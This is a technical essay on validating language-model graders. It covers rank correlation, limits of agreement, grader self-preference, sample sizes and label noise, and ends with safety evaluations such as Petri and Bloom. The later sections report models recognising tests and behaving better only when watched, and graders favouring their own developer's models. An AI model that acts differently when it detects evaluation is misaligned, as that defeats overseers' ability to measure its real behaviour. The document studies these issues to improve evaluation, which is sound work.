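Researchers disagree about which of the two tests a grader should pass. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) argue for rank correlation in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*. They argue that measures of absolute agreement treat all raters as interchangeable users of a common scale, but a language model and a panel of people do not share one. Two teachers, for example, can rank essays in the same order even if one never gives full marks.

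Their own check compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 16 practising managers. Both rated business advice for ten scenarios from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Across the 40 comparisons with the managers' average, rho was 0.715, but only 57.5% of the grader's scores were within one point of that average. The table shows the results for each criterion.

| Criterion | Rho | Grader's mean | Managers' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
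| Quality of justification | 0.92 | 3.30 | 4.45 |
| Keeping to the constraints | 0.90 | 3.20 | 4.66 |
| Agreement with the advice | 0.70 | 3.50 | 4.59 |
| Practicality | 0.53 | 4.10 | 4.61 |

Practicality has the smallest difference in level of any criterion but also the lowest rho. Nearly all the advice got high marks for practicality, so there was little difference between the scenarios to rank.

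The managers' scores had an average pairwise rho of only 0.158, which Ozturk Birim and colleagues use as a benchmark for the grader's 0.715. This comparison overstates the grader's advantage, because the grader was compared with the average of 16 managers, which is far less noisy than one manager's scores. If all pairs of managers agreed about equally well, one manager's scores would correlate at roughly 0.34 with the average of the other 15, which is still well below the grader's result.

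Problems arise when a study validates a grader's ranking but then relies on its absolute scores. Ozturk Birim and colleagues report that when experts cleared up the ambiguities in a business question, the grader's average score for keeping to the constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53. The rank correlation supports the claim that the advice improved, but not that it improved by 1.4 points. The managers' average for this criterion was already 4.66 out of 5 on the scenarios they rated, so the same change might be much smaller on their scale.

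Medical statisticians had a similar argument decades earlier, when Bland and Altman's *Statistical Methods for Assessing Agreement Between Two Methods of Clinical Measurement* (1986) criticised the use of correlation to decide whether a new instrument could replace an old one. Two instruments' readings correlate perfectly if they lie on any rising straight line, but the instruments agree only if the readings are equal. Correlation also depends on how much the patients vary in what is being measured. A significance test of the correlation adds little, because two instruments designed to measure the same thing would almost certainly be related.

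Their alternative works with the differences. For a grader, the steps are:

1. For each answer, subtract the reference score from the grader's score: dᵢ = sᵢ − yᵢ.
2. Plot each difference against the average of the two scores, (sᵢ + yᵢ)/2.
3. Calculate the mean of the differences, d̄, and their standard deviation, s_d.
4. Calculate the limits of agreement, d̄ − 1.96 s_d and d̄ + 1.96 s_d.
5. Decide whether differences as large as these limits would matter in use.

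If the differences are roughly normal and don't depend on the level of the scores, about 95% of them fall between the limits. Someone must then judge whether the limits are narrow enough for the intended use, because statistics alone can't determine that. In one of Bland and Altman's examples, two meters measured how fast 17 people could breathe out. The correlation was 0.94 and the mean difference was only about 2 litres per minute, but the limits were nearly 80 litres per minute in either direction. They considered differences of that size unacceptable for clinical purposes.

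The method separates bias, which a developer can correct, from the error that remains after correction. For the five plans in the first section, evaluator A's limits are both 0.30, so subtracting 0.30 from its scores makes them exact. Evaluator B's limits are about −0.09 and +0.09, so subtracting a constant from its scores would not make them more accurate.

However, limits of agreement don't test order. A pass mark of 0.10 in either direction would accept evaluator B, which ranks the plans backwards. The plot would show a sign of the problem, because B's differences fall steadily from +0.06 to −0.06 as the average of the two scores rises. A plot for the decompiled code would probably slope the other way, from well below zero for raw code to slightly above zero for rewritten code. A single bias figure would hide that pattern because the two errors partly cancel.

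The method also needs scores in the same units, so it can't compare a reward model's scores with human marks unless someone first converts one scale to the other. The argument for rank correlation is strongest in such cases. But when a grader gives marks out of 5, people are likely to take those marks at face value, and a high rho is not enough to justify that use.

Published summaries can blur the difference between the two tests. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared the correlations between graders and experts in 13 of them. These ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. They warn that correlation and agreement measure different things, and describe correlation as showing whether a grader preserves the experts' order. But ten of the 13 figures are Pearson's r and only three are Spearman's rho, so the median mixes two statistics.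 Neither measures how far the grader's marks are from the experts'.

Agreement rates can also mislead, because they depend on how agreement is defined and can include matches that arise by chance. In 13 studies that reported how often the grader and experts agreed, the median rate was 83%. One grader matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In another study, 80% agreement corresponded to a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, because one rating was so common that much of the agreement could have arisen by chance.

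### When the bias depends on who wrote the answer

A grader can change the ranking of systems if it is more generous to some than to others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured one source of such bias, the tendency of language models to make the same mistakes. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did models with high accuracy, even when they came from different companies.

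Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the other models. This grader overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. It often overrated models from its own provider the most.

The reason is simple arithmetic. A model loses credit when it is right and the grader is wrong, and gains credit when both give the same wrong answer. The error in its measured accuracy is therefore

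(share of questions with the same wrong answer) − (share that the model gets right and the grader gets wrong)

Suppose the grader is right on 80% of questions. Model X comes from another provider and model Y from the grader's own.

| Share of all questions | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model and grader both right | 62% | 64% |
| Model right, grader wrong | 8% | 4% |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 6% | 12% |
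| True accuracy | 70% | 68% |
| Accuracy according to the grader | 68% | 76% |

X is the better model, but the grader puts Y ahead by 8 points, and adding more questions wouldn't correct the ranking. An exact copy of the grader would score 100%, while a model that answered every question correctly would score 80%. A grader like this can't identify a model better than itself. Graders that read and assess a written answer may behave differently, since they can sometimes recognise a correct answer they would not have produced.

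Graders may also score their own writing too highly. This is hard to measure, because a model that gives its own answers high scores may have written better answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human ratings to account for the quality of each answer, then estimates how much higher a grader scores its own answers than that quality would justify. It found self-preference in some graders, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also favoured other models from their own families.

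Subtracting the human gap from the grader's gap can falsely suggest self-preference. Suppose people rate a grader's own answers 0.5 points above the rest, and the grader's scale doubles every gap. The grader then shows a gap of 1.0, and the extra 0.5 looks like self-preference even though the grader applies the same scale to every answer. The decompiled-code study has a version of this problem, since the same company developed the grader and the model that rewrote the code. Family preference might have contributed to the exaggerated improvement, but most of the excess came from low marks for the raw code.

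The bias doesn't always favour models related to the grader. In Han and Kim's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured systems from Anthropic, a competitor. In the physics study, human markers gave almost identical average marks (66.2 and 66.4) to essays by people and by language models, but the language-model graders generally gave lower marks to the essays by language models. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming its direction.

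A grader can have a high rank correlation and still favour its own provider's systems. Suppose it ranks ten systems perfectly, except that it moves its own provider's system up two places, past two better ones. Spearman's rho is still 0.96, but anyone using the grader to compare that system with either of those two would pick the worse one. Comparing the grader's average error on its own provider's systems with its average error on the others would expose the problem.

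## How many labelled cases does a rank test need, and what counts as a pass?

A rank correlation measured on a reference set is an estimate, since another sample of candidates would give a different figure. A tester needs to know how large the error could be before comparing the estimate with a pass mark.

### An interval for Spearman's rho

The usual method begins with Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that sampling errors are roughly normal:

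z = ½ × ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)]

Bonett and Wright (2000) approximated the variance of z for Spearman's rho as

(1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)

where n is the number of labelled cases. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. The inverse transformation, ρ = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), turns its two ends back into correlations.

Suppose an evaluator has a rho of 0.86 on 40 labelled cases. Then z is 1.293 and its standard error is √(1.370/37), or 0.192. The interval for z runs from 0.916 to 1.670, so the interval for rho runs from about 0.72 to 0.93.

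With a rho of 0.9 on eight policies, z is 1.472, its standard error is √(1.405/5), or 0.530, and the interval for rho is about 0.41 to 0.99. These limits are only rough, because the approximation is poor with so few cases. The result rules out guesswork, since only 92 of the 40,320 possible orders of eight policies have a rho of 0.9 or more with the true order. But it can't distinguish an excellent evaluator from a mediocre one.

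| Labelled cases | Interval for a rho of 0.7 | Interval for a rho of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.11 to 0.95 | 0.41 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.32 to 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.47 to 0.84 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.57 to 0.80 | 0.84 to 0.94 |
| 300 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 0.87 to 0.92 |

The number of cases a test needs depends on how far the evaluator's rho is above the pass mark. If the mark is 0.80 and the whole confidence interval has to lie above it, a measured rho of 0.86 needs at least about 142 cases to pass. Because the measured rho may be lower than the true one, an evaluator whose true rho is 0.86 needs about 290 cases to have an 80% chance of passing.

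Yeadon and colleagues used the simpler variance 1/(n − 3), which suits Pearson's r but makes intervals slightly too narrow when rho is high. For the graders' rho of 0.09 on the physics essays, the two formulas give almost the same interval, from −0.17 to 0.34. Fifty-five essays were too few to rule out a weak but real ability to rank them.

### Resampling the right units

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula, so it also works for regret@k, pairwise accuracy and other statistics:

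1. Draw n cases at random from the n labelled cases, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the statistic on this new sample.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

Drawing single answers at random treats them as independent, which is wrong when they come in groups. Ten answers to one prompt share its difficulty and quirks, so an evaluator that misinterprets the prompt may misjudge all ten. Counting them as ten separate pieces of evidence makes the interval too narrow. Drawing whole prompts, with all their answers, avoids this.

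Tiwari drew individual answers, although the 300 answers came from only 100 questions, so the intervals for the two small graders are probably too narrow. If the three answers to each question were near copies, the data would be worth about 100 independent answers, and the intervals should be about 1.7 times as wide. Yeadon and colleagues avoided this problem in their essay study by analysing 55 scripts instead of 275 essays, because one author wrote all five essays in a script and the markers assessed them as one submission. Counting each essay separately would have shrunk the margin of error around a rho near zero from 0.27 to 0.12.

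For best-of-N, a tester can calculate rho within each prompt and then average the results. If 100 prompts give an average of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.35 between prompts, the standard error is 0.035 and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.53 to 0.67. Adding prompts narrows this interval more reliably than adding answers to the same prompts.

When an evaluator ranks whole systems, the unit to resample depends on the claim. Resampling prompts shows how the ranking of the tested systems might change with other prompts. A claim about new systems requires resampling the systems too. Han and Kim's graders judged 4,000 pairs of answers, but the sample size for a claim about new systems is only nine, the number of systems tested.

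The bootstrap can't make up for a tiny sample either. If an evaluator orders all eight policies correctly, every resample is also in perfect order, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. Fisher's transformation fails on the same result, because z is infinite when rho is 1.

### Noisy labels set a ceiling

Collecting more cases makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove the effect of errors in the reference scores. Write a reference score as the true value plus independent noise, y = t + e. Its reliability R is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between candidates:

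R = σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₑ²)

A perfect evaluator gives every candidate its true value t. Its correlation with the noisy reference is

σₜ² / [σₜ × √(σₜ² + σₑ²)] = √R

If the labels have a reliability of 0.64, even a perfect evaluator's scores correlate with them at only 0.8. That figure is for Pearson's r, but with normally distributed scores Spearman's rho is almost the same, at 0.79. A pass mark of 0.9 would therefore reject a perfect evaluator in any large test.

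The correlation between two people who label the same candidates independently estimates R, the reliability of one person's labels. Averaging the labels of k people raises the reliability to kR/[1 + (k − 1)R] (the Spearman–Brown formula). The table shows the highest correlation to expect from a perfect evaluator.

| Correlation between two raters | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
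| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Yeadon and colleagues estimate the reliability of a single essay marker at 0.035. At that level, raising the ceiling to 0.9 would take about 118 markers per script.

Dividing a measured correlation by the ceiling estimates the correlation with the true values. For example, a measured correlation of 0.72 with a ceiling of 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.9. This estimate is imprecise when the reliability is low or is estimated from few cases, and it can exceed 1.

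The ceiling also assumes that raters make independent errors. If they share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the formula counts that bias as signal.

### Comparing the evaluator with one more person

Agreement between humans is a natural standard for an evaluator, provided that the people and the evaluator are compared with the same reference. On the school and textbook answers, Yeadon and colleagues report an average human error of 5.1% of the available marks. When the model graders had the correct solution, the error of their average mark was 8.3%. But the reference was the majority mark, and each person's own mark counted towards it, so the human figure is too low for a fair comparison.

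Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, remove this advantage by leaving out one person at a time. Their test needs at least three annotators, the people who label the items, and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how well the grader's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and how well the left-out annotator's label matches them. The measure is the share of identical labels for categories and the root-mean-square difference for numbers.
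2. Find the share of items on which the grader matches the others at least as well as the left-out annotator does, and the share on which the annotator matches them at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the grader's share is significantly greater than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε. If so, the grader beats that annotator.
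4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several related tests.
5. Pass the grader if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The allowance reflects the savings from using a language model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose that on 100 items the grader matches the other annotators better than the left-out annotator on 15, the left-out annotator does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the grader's share is 80% and the annotator's is 85%, and the standard error of the difference is 0.059. With ε = 0.2, t is (0.05 − 0.20)/0.059, or −2.5, and the grader wins. With ε = 0.1, t is −0.8 and it doesn't. A grader can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. The allowance is largest for experts because their labels cost the most, but a wrong label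 may also do the most harm in work that needs experts. For such work, ε should reflect the harm from errors as well as the cost of labels.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets, and on nine at least one model passed with some style of prompt. The best grader usually needed fewer than 100 items to start passing with an allowance of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1. On three datasets, more items did not help.

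For numerical labels, the test measures how close the model's scores are to the annotators' scores, and its result can contradict that of a rank test. The table shows four models rating summaries from 1 to 5 without examples in the prompt. The last column gives the average share of items on which the model was at least as close to the other annotators as the annotator left out was.

| Model | Pearson's r with human ratings | At least as close as a person |
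|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.36 | 58% |
| Mistral-v3 | 0.12 | 62% |

The model with the weakest correlation comes closest to the annotators' marks most often. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an uneven spread of labels. When most summaries get the same mark, a grader can come close by giving nearly everything that mark. A tester who needs the grader to rank summaries can keep the leave-one-out design but calculate rho between the grader and the average of the remaining annotators, do the same for the annotator left out, and bootstrap the difference.

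Careless annotators can make a poor grader look good, so Calderon and colleagues want every report to include the agreement between annotators. When that agreement is low, they recommend more items and an allowance below 0.1.

Their test requires the same people to label all the items, which rarely happens in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. It resamples the items, draws several human labels for each, and replaces one of those labels with the language model's. It then compares agreement within the mixed panel and the all-human panel, using a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. The default margin for lost agreement is 10% of the human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.70, disagreement is 0.30 and the margin is 0.03. The model passes if the loss of agreement is smaller than the margin in at least 95%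 of the resamples.

In tests of 18 language models on 20 datasets, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed, and 95 passed with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly any shared judgement for a model to reproduce.

### When more than one label is defensible

Two careful people can label an ambiguous comment differently and each be right, but both tests treat disagreement between people mainly as noise around a shared judgement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing raters to pick one label for such comments can lead to the wrong choice of grader.

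Suppose 20% of raters think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 30% think only "not toxic" is, and 50% would accept either. If everyone who would accept either label picks "not toxic" when they have to choose, "toxic" gets 20% of the votes, even though 70% of raters consider it reasonable. A grader that judges the comment as these raters do, but picks "toxic" when both labels are reasonable, will appear to disagree with them.

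Guerdan and colleagues propose a different procedure:

1. Let raters select every label they consider reasonable, or add a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use.
2. Collect several ratings per item and record the share of raters who accept each label, instead of reducing the ratings to a majority vote.
3. Obtain the same shares from the grader by running it repeatedly, and compare the two sets, for example by mean squared error.
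4. Choose the threshold that will apply in use, such as blocking a comment when at least half of raters would accept "toxic".
5. Measure how often the grader and the humans fall on the same side of the threshold. If the purpose is to estimate how common toxic comments are, also compare the share of comments above it.

Guerdan and colleagues applied this to five commercial language models and a public set of comments with human toxicity ratings. The raters had picked single labels, so it was unknown how likely someone who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" was to have also accepted "toxic". The researchers assumed different values for this probability. The table shows how often two of the models made the same decision as the humans at a threshold of one half.

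| Assumed chance of also accepting "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

Agreement with the majority label selects Sonnet in every row, although Mistral Small is much better in the last two. The single-label data can't show which row is true. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, a later version of the work, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that the usual method can select a grader that performs up to 31% worse than the one chosen with sets of acceptable labels.

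The number of ratings per item also matters. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the full population of raters on 30% of items. Going from one rating to three improved the choice of grader more than any other change they tried. One rating per item on a task with a "maybe" option worked as well as three on a task without it.

### Where pass marks come from

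The best-known pass mark for a rank test is a Kendall's tau of 0.9, which comes from research on search engines. Ellen Voorhees, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ranked the same search systems using relevance labels from different people and found that the rankings usually agreed at a tau of about 0.9 or higher. Researchers later treated two rankings with a tau above 0.9 as equivalent, because changing the labeller could produce a difference of about the same size.

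That reasoning depends on the label noise and the mix of systems in one field. A tau of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs are in the right order, but it doesn't limit how much harm the other 5% can do. The evaluator that ordered 100 candidates correctly except for placing the worst one first had a tau of 0.96 and the largest possible regret. An evaluator that found the best candidate and shuffled the other 99 would have a tau near 0.02 and no regret. The 0.9 threshold is also arbitrary when there are few candidates. Two of Han and Kim's graders each reversed two of 36 pairs of systems, which gives a tau of 0.89, so they would have failed by a single pair. The 0.4 threshold from heuristic search is no more general, since it came from ten problem domains and one kind of search.

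A mark means more when it comes from the loss that the user can tolerate. Suppose scores and true values are jointly normal, r is their correlation, σ is the standard deviation of the true values, and κ is again the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Picking the highest-scoring of N candidates then gives an average regret of

(1 − r) × κ × σ

The table shows the correlation needed to keep average regret at or below 1 point.

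| Standard deviation of the true values | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 10 points | 0.94 | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.9 is higher than the top row requires but too low for the bottom row. The formula also assumes that errors are no worse among the top scores than elsewhere. The earlier blind-spot example violates that assumption, so a simulation with real labelled cases is safer.

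### A test procedure

1. State the decision. Write down what someone will do with the scores, how many candidates will compete each time, and what loss is acceptable. "Pick one of ten draft answers and lose at most 1 point on average" is a purpose that a test can check, but "measure quality" is not.

2. Sample candidates as they will occur in use. Take them from the same source and the same kinds of prompt, and label some of the evaluator's actual winners as well as a random sample. If one answer in 200 belongs to a blind spot that always scores highest, a random sample of 100 answers has a 61% chance of containing none. Best-of-100 selects such an answer 39% of the time, so labelling just ten winners would miss the fault less than 1% of the time. Report the winners separately, because their narrow range of scores makes a correlation among them hard to interpret.

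3. Include close pairs. If the evaluator will have to separate nearly equal candidates, a random sample may contain too few of them. An evaluator that orders 60% of close pairs correctly needs about 190 independent pairs for an 80% chance of an interval wholly above 50%. Pairs that share candidates are not independent, so the 780 pairs among 40 candidates provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

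4. Fix the metric and the mark before looking at the results. Choose a statistic that fits the decision, check that the mark is below the ceiling set by label noise, and decide how to handle ties. Trying many evaluators on the same cases inflates the best result. If ten graders all have a true rho of 0.80 and their sampling errors are independent, the best of them will show about 0.88 on 40 cases. A developer who has chosen a winner this way should test it again on fresh cases.

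5. Compare the lower end of the interval with the mark. An evaluator with a rho of 0.86 on 40 cases passes a mark of 0.70 but not one of 0.80. A failure of this kind may only mean that the test was too small, in which case the remedy is a new test with a larger sample of a size fixed in advance. Adding cases until the evaluator passes would give it repeated chances to pass by luck.

6. Simulate the regret. Repeatedly draw as many candidates as will compete in use, take the evaluator's choice, and record how far its reference score is below the best one. Look at the worst few percent of draws as well as the average. Noisy labels exaggerate this loss, because the highest label is partly luck. With ten candidates, a label reliability of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 10 points in the labels, even a perfect evaluator would show an average regret of about 3 points. With two sets of labels, the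 tester can pick the best candidate by one set and measure the loss with the other. That estimate is too low, because the candidate picked by noisy labels isn't always the best, so the true regret lies between the two figures on average.

7. Repeat the test after any change of evaluator or candidates. A new prompt for a grader counts as a change, and so does a new version of the model behind it. Yeadon and colleagues warn that findings about one generation of models may not carry over to the next. Candidates can also change while the evaluator stays the same. A language model in training against a reward model gradually produces different answers from those in the original reference set, so the developer needs fresh labels during training as well as before it.

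## Which safety decisions can rest on a ranking?

In a typical safety evaluation, developers run a model through simulated scenarios, and a language-model grader scores the transcripts for behavior such as deception or sabotage. Developers often use the same scores for several decisions, such as choosing which transcripts a person reads, comparing the safety of two models, checking whether a new version has improved, estimating how often the behavior occurs, and deciding whether to release the model. A good ranking is enough for choosing transcripts to read, but the other decisions need more.

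Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for evaluations of this kind. A language model called the auditor plays the user and simulates the tools, trying to draw out bad behavior from the model being tested. A grader then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Choosing transcripts for human review

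A reader who starts with the highest-scoring transcript and works down the list needs only a good ranking. Anthropic describes this use of Petri, in which the graders bring the most concerning transcripts to people's attention.

Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts are harmful, it flags 90 harmful transcripts and 495 harmless ones. A person who reads all 585 finds 90% of the harmful transcripts by reading about 6% of the total. Only 15% of the flagged transcripts are harmful, so the person spends time reading harmless ones, but this doesn't lead to a wrong conclusion.

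The main risk is a harmful transcript with a low score, because nobody will read it. Anthropic warns that Petri's grader may miss subtle misalignment. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts helps check for this. If a sample of 300 contains no harmful transcripts, the reviewer can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the unflagged transcripts are harmful. In this example, that still allows for up to 94 missed cases, slightly more than the grader found.

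Ties also make a grader less useful for sorting. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to score transcripts either 1 or 10, so a reader can't use its scores to choose among the many tied transcripts. It also underrated concerning transcripts, and Anthropic advises against using it as the only grader.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a grader that gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is low. Otherwise it searches the web for evidence, and if it is still uncertain, it passes the case to a person. The uncertainty cut-off is chosen using human-labelled cases, so that the error rate among the grader's verdicts very probably stays below a chosen limit. That limit gives little protection against rare harm. If 1% of transcripts are harmful, a grader that confidently calls every transcript harmless has an error rate of 1%.

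### Comparing two models

Developers often compare models by the share of transcripts that a grader flags. This apparent rate mixes harmful transcripts that the grader catches with harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

apparent rate = θ × T + (1 − θ) × F

Here θ is the true rate of harmful transcripts, T is the share of harmful transcripts the grader flags, and F is the share of harmless ones it flags. For the grader above, T is 90% in every row of the table.

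| | True rate | Harmless transcripts wrongly flagged | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1% | 5% | 5.85% |
| Model 2 | 2% | 5% | 6.70% |
| Model 2, with fewer false flags | 2% | 3% | 4.74% |

If the grader makes the same errors on both models, it ranks them in the right order. But although model 2 misbehaves twice as often as model 1, its apparent rate of misbehavior is only 15% higher.

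In the last row, the grader wrongly flags only 3% of model 2's harmless transcripts, perhaps because model 2 writes in a calmer tone. Model 2 then looks safer even though it is more harmful, and running more scenarios would not correct the ranking.

Even a much smaller difference, with the grader wrongly flagging 4.1% of model 2's harmless transcripts, would make the two models look equally safe. A tester would need about 9,000 labelled harmless transcripts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4.1% and 5%.

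Reading the flagged transcripts is often easier. With 10,000 transcripts per model, a person would read 585 from model 1 and confirm 90 as harmful, then read 474 from model 2 and confirm 180. Removing the false flags restores the correct order. The comparison then depends only on the grader catching a similar share of each model's harmful transcripts.

Differential bias of this kind occurs in practice. When GPT-5 graded Petri transcripts, it rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other graders did, but mostly agreed with them on models from other companies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a case outside safety in which bias reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but two graders scored Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points below Qwen because both were much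 worse at judging Gemma's answers.

The mix of scenarios can also change the ranking, even with a perfect grader. Suppose model X misbehaves in 10% of sabotage scenarios and 2% of flattery scenarios, while model Y misbehaves in 4% and 6%. With equal numbers of each type, X has the higher overall rate, 6% against 5%. If only a quarter of the scenarios are about sabotage, Y has the higher rate, 5.5% against 4%. Anthropic considers Petri's overall scores "rarely useful in absolute terms" because many scenarios don't try to elicit the behavior in question, but considers relative scores generally informative. Relying on relative scores is reasonable when one model does better across most scenarios, but less so when each model does better on some.

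### Tracking successive versions

Developers often change an evaluation while using it to track successive versions of a model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to the original 111, revised the old ones to make them more realistic, and used newer graders. After the realism changes, several models took less unprompted initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and concluded that some models were probably missing opportunities to misbehave because those opportunities had become less obvious.

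If a developer had tested an old version on the original scenarios and a new version on the revised ones, the developer could have mistaken the drop for progress. To avoid this, the developer has to run both versions on the revised scenarios and score them with the same grader.

A model can also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. The realism changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed this awareness by a median of 47%, but much of it remained. If each version recognises more tests than the last, scores can improve steadily while behaviour in real use stays the same. Even a grader that scores every transcript correctly would then rank the versions wrongly for real use.

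From the order alone, a developer also can't judge whether a rise is serious enough to delay a release.

### How developers validate safety graders

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compared graders with human scores. Bloom is an open-source tool from Anthropic for measuring one behavior in depth. A researcher describes the behavior, and language models invent scenarios, run them and score the transcripts from 1 to 10. Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher.

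The researchers hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviors, chosen from across the range of scores. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman's rho with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Gupta and colleagues note that these two probably did best partly because the team had refined the grading prompts by studying the two models' mistakes.

With 40 cases, a rho of 0.86 has an interval of about 0.72 to 0.93, which is good evidence that Opus can sort a varied pile of transcripts for review. Three features of the test make it weaker evidence for other uses:

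- There were only about three transcripts per behavior, so the test can't show whether Opus ranks transcripts well for any particular one.
- Choosing transcripts from across the score range tends to raise the correlation above what an ordinary evaluation would give.
- A correlation doesn't show how often harmless transcripts score 7 or higher, which the elicitation rate depends on.

Gupta and colleagues recognised that the cut-off matters and grouped the scores into low, medium and high. Opus agreed with people most consistently on low and high scores, and the few large disagreements showed no systematic error. This supports using the cut-off but doesn't establish an error rate. If 15 of the 40 transcripts were harmless and Opus flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 18%.

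The team also tested whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary models from versions instructed to behave in a particular way, such as flattering users. It separated the two for nine of ten behaviors. On the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. The test shows that Bloom detects large differences, but successive versions of a model may differ much less.

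In another check, Bloom ranked four Claude models for bias towards themselves in the same order as Anthropic's earlier evaluation. Four models have 24 possible orders, so the match is unlikely to be luck, although Bloom's examples copied the earlier evaluation's design. The order also depended on Bloom's settings. Gupta and colleagues measured how well the rankings agreed across settings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating model did. With four levels of reasoning, a W of 0.38 corresponds to an average rho of only 0.17 between pairs of levels. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, so that result is more reliable than the order of the other three.

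The figures published with Petri measure a grader's consistency, not its agreement with people. When the same grader scored transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A consistent grader can still be inaccurate, as Tiwari found with two small graders. Anthropic recommends checking the grader against a small set of manually reviewed transcripts before scaling up. Petri's published figures therefore support using it for exploration, but a developer who wants to rank models with it needs human labels for transcripts from those models.

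Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, provide a method for that check. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. People and a grader both score answers from the models under comparison, and a regression splits each score into parts:

score = baseline + grader effect + model effect + (grader × model) effect

The regression converts the score from an underlying scale into marks from 1 to 10. The grader effect measures uniform bias, and the grader × model effect measures differential bias, such as extra leniency towards one model. The method also gives an uncertainty range for each effect. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate it on simulated data, so their results don't validate any particular safety grader.

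### Correcting an estimated rate

An apparent rate of 5.85% is a poor estimate of a true rate of 1%, but a tester who knows T and F can work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by solving the formula for the apparent rate, p, for θ:

θ = (p − F) / (T − F)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is the true rate. For model 2 with fewer false flags, (0.0474 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02, so the models are again in the right order.

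The tester has to estimate T from labelled harmful transcripts and F from labelled harmless ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated the equivalent rates for a grader that judged whether items in different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. On labelled pairs, the grader recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the study used these rates to correct the grader's verdicts on a much larger set. The confidence intervals allow for error in both rates and for differences between papers. The study assumes that the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs, which it lists as a limitation.

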